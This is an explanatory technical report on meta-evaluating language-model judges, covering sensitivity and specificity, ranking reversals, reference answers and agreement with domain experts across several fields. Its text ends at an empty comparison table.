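# Testing a language-model judge before relying on it: specialised domains, multi-step reasoning and agreement with human labels

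## What a judge model does and why it is tested before use

A language-model judge is a language model that grades the outputs of another model. The model being graded, called the candidate here, might answer customers' questions, summarise case files or write code. The judge receives one of the candidate's outputs and a prompt describing what to look for, and it returns a verdict, often with a short explanation. The practice spread from 2023 as a substitute for human graders, who are slow and expensive. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou and colleagues, 2025) describes how judges have since come to be used to measure a model's performance, supply feedback during training and label data. In all three uses, people act on the judge's verdicts even though nobody has read most of the outputs.

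### Grading formats

In the simplest format, the judge reads one output and returns a pass, a fail or a score. A pass-or-fail question might be "Does this reply state the correct refund period?" A scale works better when faults vary in severity, such as 0 for no invented facts, 1 for minor ones and 2 for serious ones. *Atla Selene Mini* (2025), the technical report on a judge of that name, draws on more than 100 user interviews and finds that people evaluating real products prefer scores on single outputs for this reason.

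A judge can also choose between two outputs, for example by deciding which of two summaries is more faithful to a report. This suits comparing two models, but the verdict is only relative, so one summary can win even when both are bad.

The third format is a rubric, a written list of criteria, each judged separately. For a hospital discharge note, the criteria might be whether it names the drug, gives the dose and gives a follow-up date. Rubrics can be long. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), a benchmark in which models write software specifications, judges applied roughly 30 yes-or-no criteria to each response. Separate verdicts show the reader which requirements the output missed.

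In any of these formats, the judge may or may not be given a reference answer to grade against. Much of the work is comparison when there is a reference, but otherwise the judge has to know or work out what a good answer would contain, which is much harder in a specialist field. References are scarce outside benchmarks. A company, for example, uses a model to answer customers' questions because it doesn't already have the right answer to each one.

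### Small judges

*SLMJURY* (Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava, 2026) sets the upper limit for a small judge at 14 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model. Some small judges are general models used without further training. Others are fine-tuned, which means they were trained further on examples of grading. Selene Mini, which has 8 billion parameters, was trained on 577,000 such examples.

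A small judge is cheaper to use because it runs on hardware the user already owns. Commercial providers charge for the text a judge reads and writes, so the bill grows with the number of outputs. Flow AI's *Flow Judge*, a fine-tuned judge of 3.8 billion parameters released in September 2024, needs a graphics card with only 4 GB of memory. Running a judge locally also keeps the material private, which may be the deciding factor for a hospital or a bank.

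A judge whose version is fixed also helps keep scores comparable. Providers can change the model behind a service without notice, and a change of judge can move the scores even when the candidate stays the same. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, held the outputs constant and swapped the judges. On one set of deliberately tricky pairs, accuracy rose from 46.3% to 61.7% when a judge with 1.7 billion parameters was replaced by a 4-billion-parameter model from the same family. Between successive releases of another family, the MiniMax models, accuracy on pairwise data never moved by more than 2.2 percentage points. But the user of a remote service cannot tell in advance how much a change will matter. A different judge can even change which model ranks first. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five judges graded the same models on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations,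 and three different models came first depending on the judge.

Somebody who downloads a judge and keeps using the same copy avoids this problem, but also keeps any errors in the copy.

### Reliability and validity

Testing a judge is called meta-evaluation. It usually means collecting human labels on a set of outputs, running the judge on the same set and comparing the two. In *SLR-Eval*, two human reviewers independently labelled 852 criteria across 28 responses. They agreed with each other on 89.6% of the criteria, and a single judge verdict agreed with a reviewer on 89.9% (a Cohen's κ of 0.74, which measures agreement beyond chance). A judge can therefore pass such a test, at least on that material and with a sample of that size.

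The comparison with people is necessary because a judge can be reliable without being valid, or valid without being reliable. Reliability means that the judge gives the same output the same verdict each time, and validity means that the verdict is right. Chehbouni and colleagues treat random error, which scatters repeated measurements, as a failure of reliability, and systematic error, which pushes them in a consistent direction, as a failure of validity.

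Reliability is much easier to check than validity because it needs no human labels, but a reliable judge is not necessarily valid. Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, measured both in two small judges (the title uses "reliability" for roughly what this report calls validity). Nine people scored 300 responses from 0 to 100, and each judge scored every response three times. LLaMA-3-8B gave the same score all three times for 97.3% of the responses, and Qwen2.5-7B did so for 92.3%. Their correlations with the average human score were only 0.275 and 0.340, on a scale where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Human disagreement does not explain these low correlations, because the scores of any two people correlated at 0.967 on average.

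Those correlations deserve somewhat less weight because all 300 responses came from one very weak model of 124 million parameters, and correlations tend to fall when the graded items differ little in quality. This objection does not apply to the other result, that the judges were consistently too generous, by 23 and 9.5 points on average.

*A Judge Should Know What Changed* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) compares such a judge to a thermometer stuck at one reading, which is consistent but measures nothing. The researchers edited scientific claims, sometimes changing only the wording and sometimes making a small change so that the claim overreached its evidence. Human annotators confirmed which edits were which. Across seven judges, tuned to be about equally steady, the verdict stayed the same after 94.5% of the harmless edits but changed after only 31.9% of the edits that should have changed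 it. The judges' steadiness did not indicate how often they would catch overclaiming. Overclaiming is a narrow and subtle fault, so the 31.9% figure may not carry over to cruder ones.

Human labels are also an imperfect standard. Chehbouni and colleagues point to vague instructions and shifting definitions in decades of human grading. Agreement with bad labels is weak evidence that a judge works. Still, testing a judge requires some outside standard, and for most jobs the careful labels of competent people are the best one available.

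### The judge's verdict against the human label

With a pass/fail judge, every labelled output falls into one of four cells. The table below shows an invented candidate, A, with 3,000 outputs.

| | People label it faulty | People label it sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Judge flags it** | 120 (fault caught) | 90 (false alarm) | 210 |
| **Judge passes it** | 180 (fault missed) | 2,610 (correct pass) | 2,790 |
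| **Total** | 300 | 2,700 | 3,000 |

Three quantities follow from it.

- **Prevalence** is the share of outputs that are in fact faulty: 300 of 3,000, or 10%.
- **Sensitivity** is the share of faulty outputs that the judge flags: 120 of 300, or 40%.
- **Specificity** is the share of sound outputs that the judge passes: 2,610 of 2,700, or 96.67%.

Prevalence describes the candidate, while sensitivity and specificity describe how the judge performs on that candidate's outputs. Describing the judge requires both sensitivity and specificity, because overall agreement hides too much. This judge agrees with the human label on 2,730 outputs, or 91%, but a judge that passed every output would score 90%.

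Papers differ in which outcome they call "positive", so readers should check the definition before comparing sensitivity and specificity. In this table a faulty output is the positive case, just as disease is in a medical test. Several papers on judges count a correct answer as positive, so their sensitivity is the specificity given here. It is safest to report the two error rates directly. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) does this for a judge with ten-item checklists. The judge accepted 10.4% of the items that were absent from an answer and rejected 0.1% of those that were present. If an absent item counts as a fault, its sensitivity is 89.6% and its specificity is 99.9%. The judge errs towards leniency, since it accepts absent items far more often than it rejects present ones.

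The share of outputs that the judge flags depends on all three quantities. Collot, Fraser and colleagues (2025), in *Balanced Accuracy*, give the relation, which in the terms used here is:

flagged rate = sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence)

The first term covers the faults the judge catches, and the second covers its false alarms. For candidate A, the sum is 0.40 × 0.10 + 0.0333 × 0.90, or 7.0%, which matches the 210 flags in the table but is below the true failure rate of 10%.

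### Why the test comes first

A judge model is cheap to run, so people may hope that even a mediocre one's mistakes will average out if it grades 100,000 outputs.

A larger sample reduces only some of the error in the flagged rate. Random sampling error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so a hundred times as many outputs leave a tenth of the error. But the flagged rate then settles on a value determined by the true failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity, whatever the sample size. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a judge with, in this report's terms, a sensitivity of 70% and a specificity of 90%. If half the outputs are faulty, the judge flags 40%. If a tenth are faulty, it flags 16%. The flagged rate matches the true rate only when a quarter of the outputs are faulty, because missed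 faults and false alarms happen to cancel out. In the paper's simulations with 1,000 outputs, the usual 95% confidence interval around the raw rate almost never contained the true rate, except at a few failure rates. A larger sample would have narrowed the interval without correcting this bias.

The verdicts alone don't reveal the judge's errors either. A flagged rate of 7.0% could come from a perfect judge and a candidate that fails 7% of the time, or from the judge in the table and a candidate that fails 10% of the time. It could also come from a judge with the same specificity but a sensitivity of 20%, if the candidate fails 22% of the time. The flagged rate is a single number that depends on three unknowns, which are the candidate's failure rate and the judge's sensitivity and specificity. More elaborate statistics computed from the verdicts alone have the same problem. Zhu computed a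 standard coefficient of internal consistency on the checklist judge's verdicts and got 0.5223, almost the same as the 0.5231 for error-free verdicts on the same answers. Yet, according to *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), most existing evaluation pipelines either treat the judge's verdicts as the truth or adjust them with rules of thumb.

A judge that misses most faults can still identify the better of two candidates, as long as it errs at the same rates on both. Collot and colleagues show that the measured difference between the candidates is then the true difference multiplied by sensitivity + specificity − 1 (a quantity known as Youden's J). For any judge better than chance, this shrinks the difference but keeps its direction.

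Problems arise when the error rates differ. Suppose candidate B handles specialist material that the judge assesses poorly. B fails 20% of the time, twice as often as A, and the judge detects only 20% of B's faults. The judge's specificity is 96.67% for both candidates.

| | Candidate A | Candidate B |
|---|---|---|
| True failure rate | 10% | 20% |
| Faults the judge catches | 40% | 20% |
| Caught faults, as a share of all outputs | 4.0% | 4.0% |
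| False alarms, as a share of all outputs | 3.0% | 2.7% |
| **Flagged rate** | **7.0%** | **6.7%** |

B has twice as many faults as the other candidate, but the judge catches half as large a share of them, so it catches the same number in each. B gets fewer false alarms only because it has fewer sound outputs for the judge to flag by mistake. The judge therefore ranks B, the worse candidate, slightly ahead.

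With 3,000 outputs from each candidate, the gap of a third of a percentage point is about half its standard error, and a careful analyst would call the result a tie. If there were 100,000 outputs from each, the same gap would be about three standard errors, and the analyst would confidently but wrongly conclude that B is better.

The numbers are invented, but Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found the same reversal in real data. On a set of biology questions, Gemma 3 12B answered 76.6% correctly and Qwen 2.5 7B answered 71.8%. The judge, Mistral Large, which is not a small model, credited them with 69.9% and 82.6% respectively. The confidence interval for the judged difference ran from about 8 to 17 points in favour of the weaker model. The cause here was a difference in specificity, as the judge failed about a quarter of Gemma's correct answers and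 about 1% of Qwen's. The judge saw each model's reasoning with the final answer removed, so some of its "errors" may have been fair verdicts on poor reasoning that reached the right multiple-choice answer. Even so, anyone choosing a model by the judge's figures would have chosen the wrong one.

Reversals are not inevitable. When Lee and colleagues ranked six chat models by judges' raw verdicts over 100 random splits of the data, GPT-4.1 reproduced the full human order in 86 splits and Gemini-3-Flash in none. They could see this difference because they had human labels to compare with the verdicts.

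Labels are expensive, particularly when only specialists can supply them. If A fails 10% of the time and B 20%, people must read about 1,000 of A's outputs and 500 of B's to find 100 faulty ones from each. The judge would catch around 40 of A's faults and around 20 of B's. Without labels, even 100,000 outputs would not reveal this difference. It is too large to put down to chance, so the user would know before ranking the candidates that the judge was not fit to compare them. Flow AI has an interest in people using its own judge, but strongly recommends such a meta-evaluation before anyone deploys it on specialised or highly complex work.

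## Check whether the judge could answer the questions itself

A judge with no reference answer must work out the right answer itself. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) includes an accounting question about the expense a company should report in its 2023 accounts for a two-year telephone lease. The lease starts on 1 April 2023, and the company pays $3,000 upfront and $9,000 at the end of each year of the lease. Under the accounting standard, the company can spread the $21,000 total evenly over the two years, so the expense for the nine months in 2023 is $7,875. If a candidate instead reported the $3,000 actually paid in 2023, in a fluent answer with correct arithmetic, a judge that did not know the rule would have no reason to flag the error.

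Gaps in a judge's knowledge also cause it to reject correct answers. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) noticed in *Variation in Verification* that judges tend to write their own solution and compare the candidate's with it. On hard problems, the judge's own solution contained a mistake in 39.1% of wrongful rejections. A user can therefore learn a good deal about where a judge will fail by having it answer the questions first.

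### Agreement on questions the judge got right and wrong

Krumdick and colleagues (revised April 2026) tested this link directly. Financial professionals wrote the 160 questions in BFF-Bench, with full reference answers, spending about an hour on each. The researchers added 40 maths and reasoning questions from MT-Bench. Six models answered all 200 questions, and three people labelled each of the 1,200 responses as correct, incorrect or "not sure". Any error made a response incorrect. The researchers excluded the 14% of responses whose labels showed no consensus or a consensus of "not sure". They released the labelled responses as the VERDICTS dataset.

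Five of the six models then served as judges, with no reference answer, their own answer as the reference, or the human-written one. Each judge had also answered the questions as a candidate, so the researchers knew which ones it had got right. The table gives Cohen's κ between the judge's choices and the human labels when the judge picked the correct response from a pair.

| Judge | Judge had answered correctly: no reference | own answer | human reference | Judge had answered wrongly: no reference | own answer | human reference |
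|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.86 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.16 | 0.83 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.79 | 0.86 | 0.93 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.92 |
| Yi 1.5 34B | 0.31 | 0.53 | 0.77 | 0.13 | 0.02 | 0.56 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.91 | −0.08 | −0.08 | 0.75 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.78 | 0.21 | 0.14 | 0.63 |

On questions Phi-4 had got wrong, its judgements agreed with human labels no better than chance (κ = −0.08). Giving it a human reference answer raised κ to 0.75, and doing the same for Qwen 2.5 7B raised κ from 0.21 to 0.63. Using the judge's own answer as the reference helped on questions it had got right, but left agreement unchanged or lowered it on the others.

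Agreement followed the same pattern but was lower when the judge graded one response at a time. Without a reference, κ ranged from 0.23 to 0.61 on questions the judge had answered correctly and from 0.03 to 0.18 on the rest.

Part of the gap is probably that the questions a judge gets wrong produce responses that are harder for anyone to grade. But most of the agreement was restored by a reference, which does not make a response easier to read. Self-preference may also contribute, since some of the faulty responses were the judge's own, and the judges accepted those more readily than other models' errors. More generally, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) found in *When Does Verification Pay Off?* that judges accepted more wrong answers when their own solutions were more like the candidate's. In the one-at-a-time test, however, only about a sixth of the responses came from the judge itself,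 which seems too few to explain a gap of this size.

### Why an overall figure hides the problem

Suppose a judge is 90% accurate on questions it can answer and 55% accurate on the rest, where it does little better than a coin toss. If *a* is the share of questions it can answer, then

overall accuracy = 0.90 × *a* + 0.55 × (1 − *a*)

This gives 86.5% on a benchmark where the judge can answer nine questions in ten, and 69% on a specialist job where it can answer four in ten. The judge's performance on each kind of question is the same in both settings, and only the mix has changed.

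These accuracies are invented, but the share of questions a judge can answer does vary this way in practice. Phi-4 answered 77.5% of the MT-Bench questions correctly and 51.9% of the finance questions. If the two invented accuracies applied to Phi-4, its overall accuracy would be about 82% on MT-Bench and 73% on finance. A user who saw only the MT-Bench figure could not predict the finance one.

Overall κ can mislead even more, because it is not an average of the κ values in the two groups. When GPT-4o graded single responses without a reference, its overall κ was 0.47, higher than its κ on both the questions it had answered correctly (0.46) and the others (0.16). This can happen because people mark more responses correct on easy questions than on hard ones. A judge that passed every response to an easy question and failed every response to a hard one would have a κ of zero within each group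 but a positive κ overall.

### Newer judges

All the judges in *No Free Labels* date from 2024, and current models know more. Two studies from 2026 still found the same weakness.

Kranti and Vajjala (2026), in *LLM Judges Can Be Too Generous When There Is No Reference Answer*, tested judges in three languages. Without a reference answer, the judges credited too many wrong answers. Adding one reversed as many as 85% of the verdicts in the most extreme settings, and where human labels existed, the reversals generally agreed with them. *Reference-Free Rating of LLM Responses via Latent Information* (2025) tested 12 judges, including Selene Mini, and found that their scores without a reference were similarly generous, bunching near the top of the scale.

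*Reliability of Language-Model Judges for Quantitative Scientific Question Answering* (Han, Zhou and Yuan, 2026) compared Claude Opus 5.5, a recent frontier model, with two small judges. The 755 questions were about perovskite solar cells, and a program computed the correct answers from 45,441 device records. Six question-answering systems, all built on Qwen3-14B, produced 4,530 answers, of which 20.4% were correct. The table shows each judge's agreement (κ) with grading based on the computed answers.

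| Judge | With the computed answer | With retrieved passages | With neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.982 | 0.576 | 0.557 |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.673 | 0.226 | 0.087 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.621 | 0.248 | 0.112 |

With neither aid, Opus rejected 30.7% of the correct answers and accepted 11.1% of the wrong ones. These questions are close to a worst case because many require a median or a trend across hundreds of papers, which a model is unlikely to be able to recall. But Opus also accepted 35.0% of the wrong answers to questions about a single paper. Papers on solar cells report many devices, and a judge cannot determine from a plausible efficiency figure alone whether it belongs to the best cell or to a control.

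Han and colleagues did not split the verdicts by whether the judge could answer the question, but their data allow a rough comparison. One of the six systems was Qwen3-14B answering from memory, without searching the papers, and it got 4.2% of the questions right. A compressed copy of the same model, used as a judge without the computed answers, reached a κ of 0.087. Asking it a sample of the questions first would have given ample warning. Both small judges also ranked the from-memory system first of the six, although it was the worst, and Qwen3-8B accepted 91.3% of that system's wrong answers.

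### Reference answers and their risks

A judge given a correct reference doesn't need to be able to answer the question itself, so a small judge may be good enough. In the single-response test of Krumdick and colleagues, Qwen 2.5 7B with human references reached an overall κ of 0.63, against 0.47 for the much stronger GPT-4o without them. In the solar-cell study, which used newer models, Qwen3-8B with the computed answers likewise beat Opus without them. *Reference-Guided Verdict* (2024) had already reported that models with a reference could accurately grade questions they had failed themselves.

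Some of the gain in *No Free Labels* comes from the study's design, though. The annotators saw the same references as the judges and were told to grade "as if the reference is correct". An error in a reference would have misled both the annotator and the judge, and their matching grades would have counted as agreement.

A reference with a subtle error can be worse than none. Krumdick and colleagues edited the human references to reach a wrong answer while keeping their style. On the questions that GPT-4o could answer, κ across the five judges was 0.46 with no reference and 0.21 with a subtly wrong one. A reference from an unrelated question did not lower κ (0.50), presumably because a judge can detect that it is irrelevant.

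Faulty references are also common. The researchers checked the 40 MT-Bench references, which GPT-4 had written, and found that 15 had a wrong answer or invalid reasoning. One gives the area of a triangle as 0 instead of 3 because of a sign error. A judge using that reference would penalise correct answers.

Instead of writing every reference from scratch, experts can check ones written by a stronger model, which should usually take less time. On the same questions, references that GPT-4o wrote and people verified gave a κ of 0.61, compared with 0.69 for human-written ones. The verified references therefore achieved about two thirds of the gain that human-written ones gave over no reference. Checking is enough only for questions the stronger model can answer. GPT-4o got about a third of the finance questions wrong, and a person would have to correct or replace those answers.

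A judge may also ignore a correct reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) replaced reference answers with false ones and told 13 judges to grade against the reference they were given. The judges often rejected answers that matched it. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 77.1% with plausible replacements, and from 98.5% to 49.8% with random ones, some of them absurd. GPT-5 lost only 1.3 and 2.3 points, so newer models may largely avoid the problem, but larger models within a family were not reliably better than smaller ones. This matters for proprietary work, where the right answer may contradict public knowledge. If a company gives 45 days for refunds and most shops give 30, its judge could mark the correct reply as wrong.

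References suit questions with one acceptable answer. A good summary can take many forms, so a judge that compares it with a single reference summary may penalise harmless differences. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), a reference led the judge to flag correct sentences in summaries more often, although under one of the two scoring methods the increase could have been due to chance.

The judge can instead receive source material that contains the answer. In another test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) was 0.645 with no help, 0.852 with the relevant knowledge and 0.919 with a reference. Source material helps only if it contains the answer. The retrieved passages barely helped Opus in the solar-cell study, because eight passages cannot establish a median across hundreds of papers.

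### When checking is easier than answering

A person can check a completed Sudoku in a minute, however long it took to solve, because every row, column and box must contain each digit once. If all answers were this easy to check, it wouldn't matter much whether the judge could answer the questions itself.

Lu and colleagues looked for this advantage in nine sets of tasks. They measured how much more often the candidate's answers were correct when a judge had accepted them than they were overall. The gains were larger for Sudoku, logic puzzles, and school and competition mathematics than for everyday knowledge, social science and advanced natural science, where checking an answer takes essentially the same knowledge as giving it. Much specialist work combines both kinds of task. In the telephone lease, any competent judge can check the arithmetic, but it needs to know the accounting rule to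 tell whether the ​calculation is the right one.

Even in mathematics, the advantage depends on the model that wrote the answer. In tests by Zhou and colleagues, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those made by the stronger Qwen3-32B. Weak models tend to contradict themselves, while strong ones tend to build a consistent argument on an early mistake. Checking each step separately may help catch such mistakes.

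A judge that fails a factual question may still grade answers to it correctly. In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) trained eight open models on invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease, and the models learned to recognise the right answer before they could produce it. But this happened only at intermediate levels of exposure to a fact. With too little training data, the models could neither produce the answer nor recognise it, and a judge will usually have seen too little about a company's internal rules to do either.

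Facts that change create the opposite problem. When Davidson and colleagues retrained models on a new version of a fact, the models gave the new answer but often still accepted the old one. Such a judge would answer a question about a drug dose correctly and still pass a candidate that gave last year's dose.

### Running the check

The check needs a sample of real questions and some of the experts' time.

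1. Draw perhaps 200 questions from the actual job, keeping its usual mix of topics.
2. Have the judge answer each one, with any documents it will have when grading but without a reference. Several attempts per question help to separate knowledge from luck.
3. Ask experts to mark these answers as right or wrong, without telling them which model wrote them.
4. Have experts label the candidate's outputs on the same questions, and run the judge on those outputs.
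5. Compute the judge's agreement with the experts separately for the questions it got right and the questions it got wrong.

Suppose the judge answers 80 of the 200 questions correctly. It agrees with the experts on 72 of the 80 outputs for those questions (90%) and on 66 of the other 120 (55%). Overall agreement is still the 69% calculated earlier, but the split shows that most of the disagreements are on questions the judge got wrong. Computing sensitivity and specificity within each group is also useful, because candidates tend to fail the same questions as the judge, so the group of questions it got wrong will usually contain more faulty outputs.

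If the judge agrees poorly with human labels only on questions it could not answer itself, it needs verified references or source material for those questions, or people should grade them. Once the judge is in use, however, nobody knows which questions it would have got wrong, so the user has to predict them from something known in advance, such as the topic. A judge that fails on leases but does well on tax can still grade the tax questions. If its wrong answers are scattered across every topic, all the questions need references.

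Poor agreement in both groups suggests a cause other than missing knowledge, perhaps vague instructions or a candidate whose errors are hard to spot. A judge that can answer a question may still grade responses to it poorly. In *No Free Labels*, Qwen 2.5 7B reached a κ of only 0.31 when it graded single responses without a reference, on questions it had answered correctly.

If the field's facts change over time, some of the labelled outputs should give outdated answers. If the judge will use references, a few of the references should contradict common knowledge, as the 45-day refund period does, to test whether the judge follows them.

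## Compare judges with experts in specialist fields

Having the judge answer the questions itself works best when an answer is either right or wrong, but the quality of much specialist work depends on more than correctness. A meal plan for somebody with diabetes can be accurate but too complicated to follow, and a legal opinion can reach the right result for a bad reason. Researchers have compared judges with experts on work of this kind in law, finance, healthcare, oil drilling and computer security. In some studies the judge did little better than chance, and in others it agreed with the experts about as well as the experts agreed with each other.

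### Overall preferences and broad criteria

*Limitations of the LLM-as-a-Judge Approach for Evaluating LLM Outputs* (Szymanski, Ziems and colleagues, 2024) compared GPT-4 as a judge with ten dietitians and ten clinical psychologists. GPT-4o and GPT-3.5-turbo each answered 25 requests for advice in dietetics and 25 in mental health, all written for the study. The dietitians picked the better answers in dietetics, and the psychologists did the same in mental health. GPT-4 agreed with the dietitians 64% of the time and with the psychologists 60%. Chance agreement would be 50%. An "expert persona", a prompt telling the judge to act as an expert in the field, raised these figures to 68% and 64%. The dietitians agreed with each other 75% of the time, and the psychologists 72%.

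These models are long out of date, but the reasons the experts and the judge gave for their choices are still useful. The experts rejected answers that were inaccurate or could do harm. One psychologist objected to a reply that suggested a probable diagnosis from a couple of vague symptoms. The judge often missed such problems and mostly restated details from the answers. It also tended to treat a longer answer as a clearer one, while the experts preferred short, simple answers that would not overwhelm a client.

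For each field, ten lay people made the same choices, and GPT-4 agreed with them 80% of the time in both. A company that had tested this judge against its non-specialist staff would have overestimated how often it agreed with experts. The researchers suspect that lay people's preferences shaped the model during training.

They also asked narrower questions, such as which answer was more accurate. The table shows how often the judge agreed with the experts.

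| Question | Plain prompt: dietetics | Plain prompt: mental health | Expert persona: dietetics | Expert persona: mental health |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 56% | 80% | 67% | 80% |
| Clarity | 55% | 70% | 60% | 40% |
| Educational context | 55% | 60% | 45% | 70% |
| Personalisation | 56% | 67% | 44% | 67% |
| Professional standards | 80% | 64% | 80% | 73% |
| Overall preference | 64% | 60% | 68% | 64% |

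The large differences between rows are based on few questions. Each field had only 50 of these narrower questions, or about ten per row, so one changed verdict moves a figure by about ten points. The persona's overall gain of four points may come from a single request out of 25. The table is therefore weak evidence that a persona helps, or that the judge was safe to use for accuracy in mental health.

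A judge can also fail to tell weak work from strong. Karp, Kubaszewska and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam*, tested three models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber, which rules on disputes over public contracts. In the written part, candidates draft a judgment for a case they are given. The official examining committee and GPT-4o both marked the three models' answers.

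| Paper written by | Committee: total out of 100 | GPT-4o: total out of 100 | Committee: legal provisions, out of 30 | GPT-4o: legal provisions, out of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 | 0 | 28 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 | 0 | 28 |
| Bielik 2.6 (11B) | 8 | 85 | 0 | 28 |

The pass mark was 50, so the committee failed all three papers and GPT-4o would have passed them all. The committee's marks spanned 29 points and GPT-4o's only 5. Most of the gap between the committee's marks and GPT-4o's came from the legal substance. The papers cited provisions that did not exist or did not apply, but they read so well that they at first looked valid even to the committee.

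According to Karp and colleagues, GPT-4o received the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis along with the papers. But the criteria were broad. One awarded up to 30 points for using laws that exist, are necessary and apply to the case, and GPT-4o still had to determine whether each citation met that description.

Three papers are a very small sample, and the committee's marks are open to question. According to the paper, the committee faulted Claude's judgment for naming one adjudicator instead of three, but faulted GPT-4.1's judgment in the same case for naming several instead of one. Still, that kind of inconsistency cannot explain a difference between 0 and 28 points on every paper.

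In *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques*, Namazov, Koref and Habernal (2026) gave judges an even more open question. They took ten cases in which the European Court of Human Rights had found a violation. A legal expert and two automatic methods each picked out the passages that seemed to explain the ruling, giving 30 sets. A second expert decided whether each set supported the finding of a violation and whether it was enough to reach that finding. Many of the automatic selections were fragments such as "stated that, based", and the expert rejected most of them on both counts.

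Three open models, Llama 3.1 70B, Mixtral 8x7B and Gemma 2 27B, then judged the same sets. Their κ with the second expert ranged from −0.23 to 0.40 when the prompt contained no worked examples. The best result, Llama's on sufficiency, had a 95% confidence interval from 0.05 to 0.71, which spans almost no agreement to substantial agreement. Adding the expert's verdicts on four other cases to the prompt narrowed the models' range of κ on sufficiency to 0.20 to 0.30, but lowered Llama's. The study gives no reason to trust these judges, but 30 items and one expert are too few to establish how bad they are.

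### Criteria written by experts

Agreement has been higher where experts decided in advance what a good output must contain. For *PRBench*, a benchmark of professional questions, Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) recruited 182 specialists in law and finance, who wrote 1,100 questions and, for each one, 10 to 30 criteria that an answer either meets or does not. To choose a judge, the researchers had two experts and three models mark GPT-5's and Claude Sonnet 4.5's answers to 101 of the questions. The average κ with the two experts was 0.605 for GPT-4.1, 0.603 for o4-mini and 0.535 for Claude Haiku 4.5, compared with 0.589 between the experts themselves.

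The two stronger judges therefore agreed with each expert about as well as the experts agreed with each other, although the experts did not agree especially closely. If the dietitians in the 2024 study chose each of the two answers about equally often, their 75% agreement corresponds to a κ of about 0.50, and the judge's 64% to about 0.28. Experts agreed with each other to a similar extent in both studies, but the judge fell well short of that level only in the earlier one.

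Criteria can also cover a whole type of output instead of a single question. Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026), in *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, studied chatbot replies to users who show signs of psychosis. They worked with clinical psychologists and psychiatrists to write seven yes-or-no questions that apply to any such reply. One is whether the reply challenges the user's delusion, which counts as a fault because it may lead the user to look for more evidence for the belief. A judge without this criterion might well have credited the reply for correcting a false claim.

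Two people each answered the seven questions for 64 replies, giving 448 verdicts per person. They agreed with a κ of 0.80 and settled their differences by discussion. Against the agreed verdicts, κ was 0.75 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.68 for Qwen 32B and 0.56 for Kimi K2. A majority vote of the three models reached 0.74, no better than Gemini alone.

The closest agreement was in computer security. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had AI agents investigate ten computers that the researchers had hacked, then report what had happened and how to repair the damage. Security experts divided the ten cases into 280 checkpoints, each tied to evidence such as a scheduled task that the attacker left behind to regain access. Three frontier models (Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro) scored every checkpoint, and the researchers averaged their scores. A security expert who had not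 seen the scores graded 60 of the checkpoints, each for ten agent runs. The expert's grades correlated with the judges' average at 0.96, with a weighted κ of 0.94.

That 0.94 is not comparable with the 0.60 in law and finance, because weighted κ gives partial credit for near misses, such as a 2 where the expert gave a 3, and ordinary κ does not. Averaging the three judges' scores also removes some of each judge's errors. Any two judges gave the same score on only 72% to 75% of the checkpoints, so a user who runs a single judge should expect somewhat lower agreement with the expert.

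### Differences between criteria

A judge with good overall agreement may have poor agreement on one of its criteria. In the psychosis study, κ ranged from 0.34 to 1.00 across criteria. A judge with a κ of 0.34 on whether a reply validates a delusion would be unsafe for that question, even if it reliably detected a missing referral to a doctor.

These figures are less certain than the overall one because each criterion has only 64 verdicts. When both answers are common, a κ of 0.34 from 64 verdicts has a margin of error of about ±0.2, and the margin is wider when one answer is rare. Anyone relying on a particular criterion therefore needs enough labelled outputs for that criterion alone.

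*LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, May 2026), a review of 134 studies, shows how much agreement varies within one field. Across the ten studies whose κ it compares, the values range from 0.59 to 0.88, with a median of 0.78. One judge checked 13,290 individual statements in summaries of hospital stays and agreed with experts on 89% of them. Agreement was 73% in a study of mental-health counselling, where the criteria were more subjective.

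But even narrow questions can be hard. In another study in the review, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a medical term had been linked to the correct concept, a broader one, a narrower one or an unrelated one. It agreed with experts only 66% of the time, the lowest figure among the 13 studies that reported percentage agreement. Choosing among these four options requires exact knowledge of how medical concepts relate.

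Agreement can also depend on which outputs the test includes. Li and colleagues cite a study in which Claude Opus 4.6 checked medical concepts and reached a κ of 0.78 with human annotators. When the researchers altered the concepts, κ fell to 0.24. Some of that drop could reflect a different mix of right and wrong items, which also affects κ. But someone who tested the judge only on unaltered concepts would have approved it without learning that it agreed much less with the annotators on altered ones.

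### What the studies with high agreement have in common

The table sets out the main comparisons. Where a study tested several judges, it shows the best one.

| Study | What the judge decided | What experts had supplied | Judge | Agreement with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
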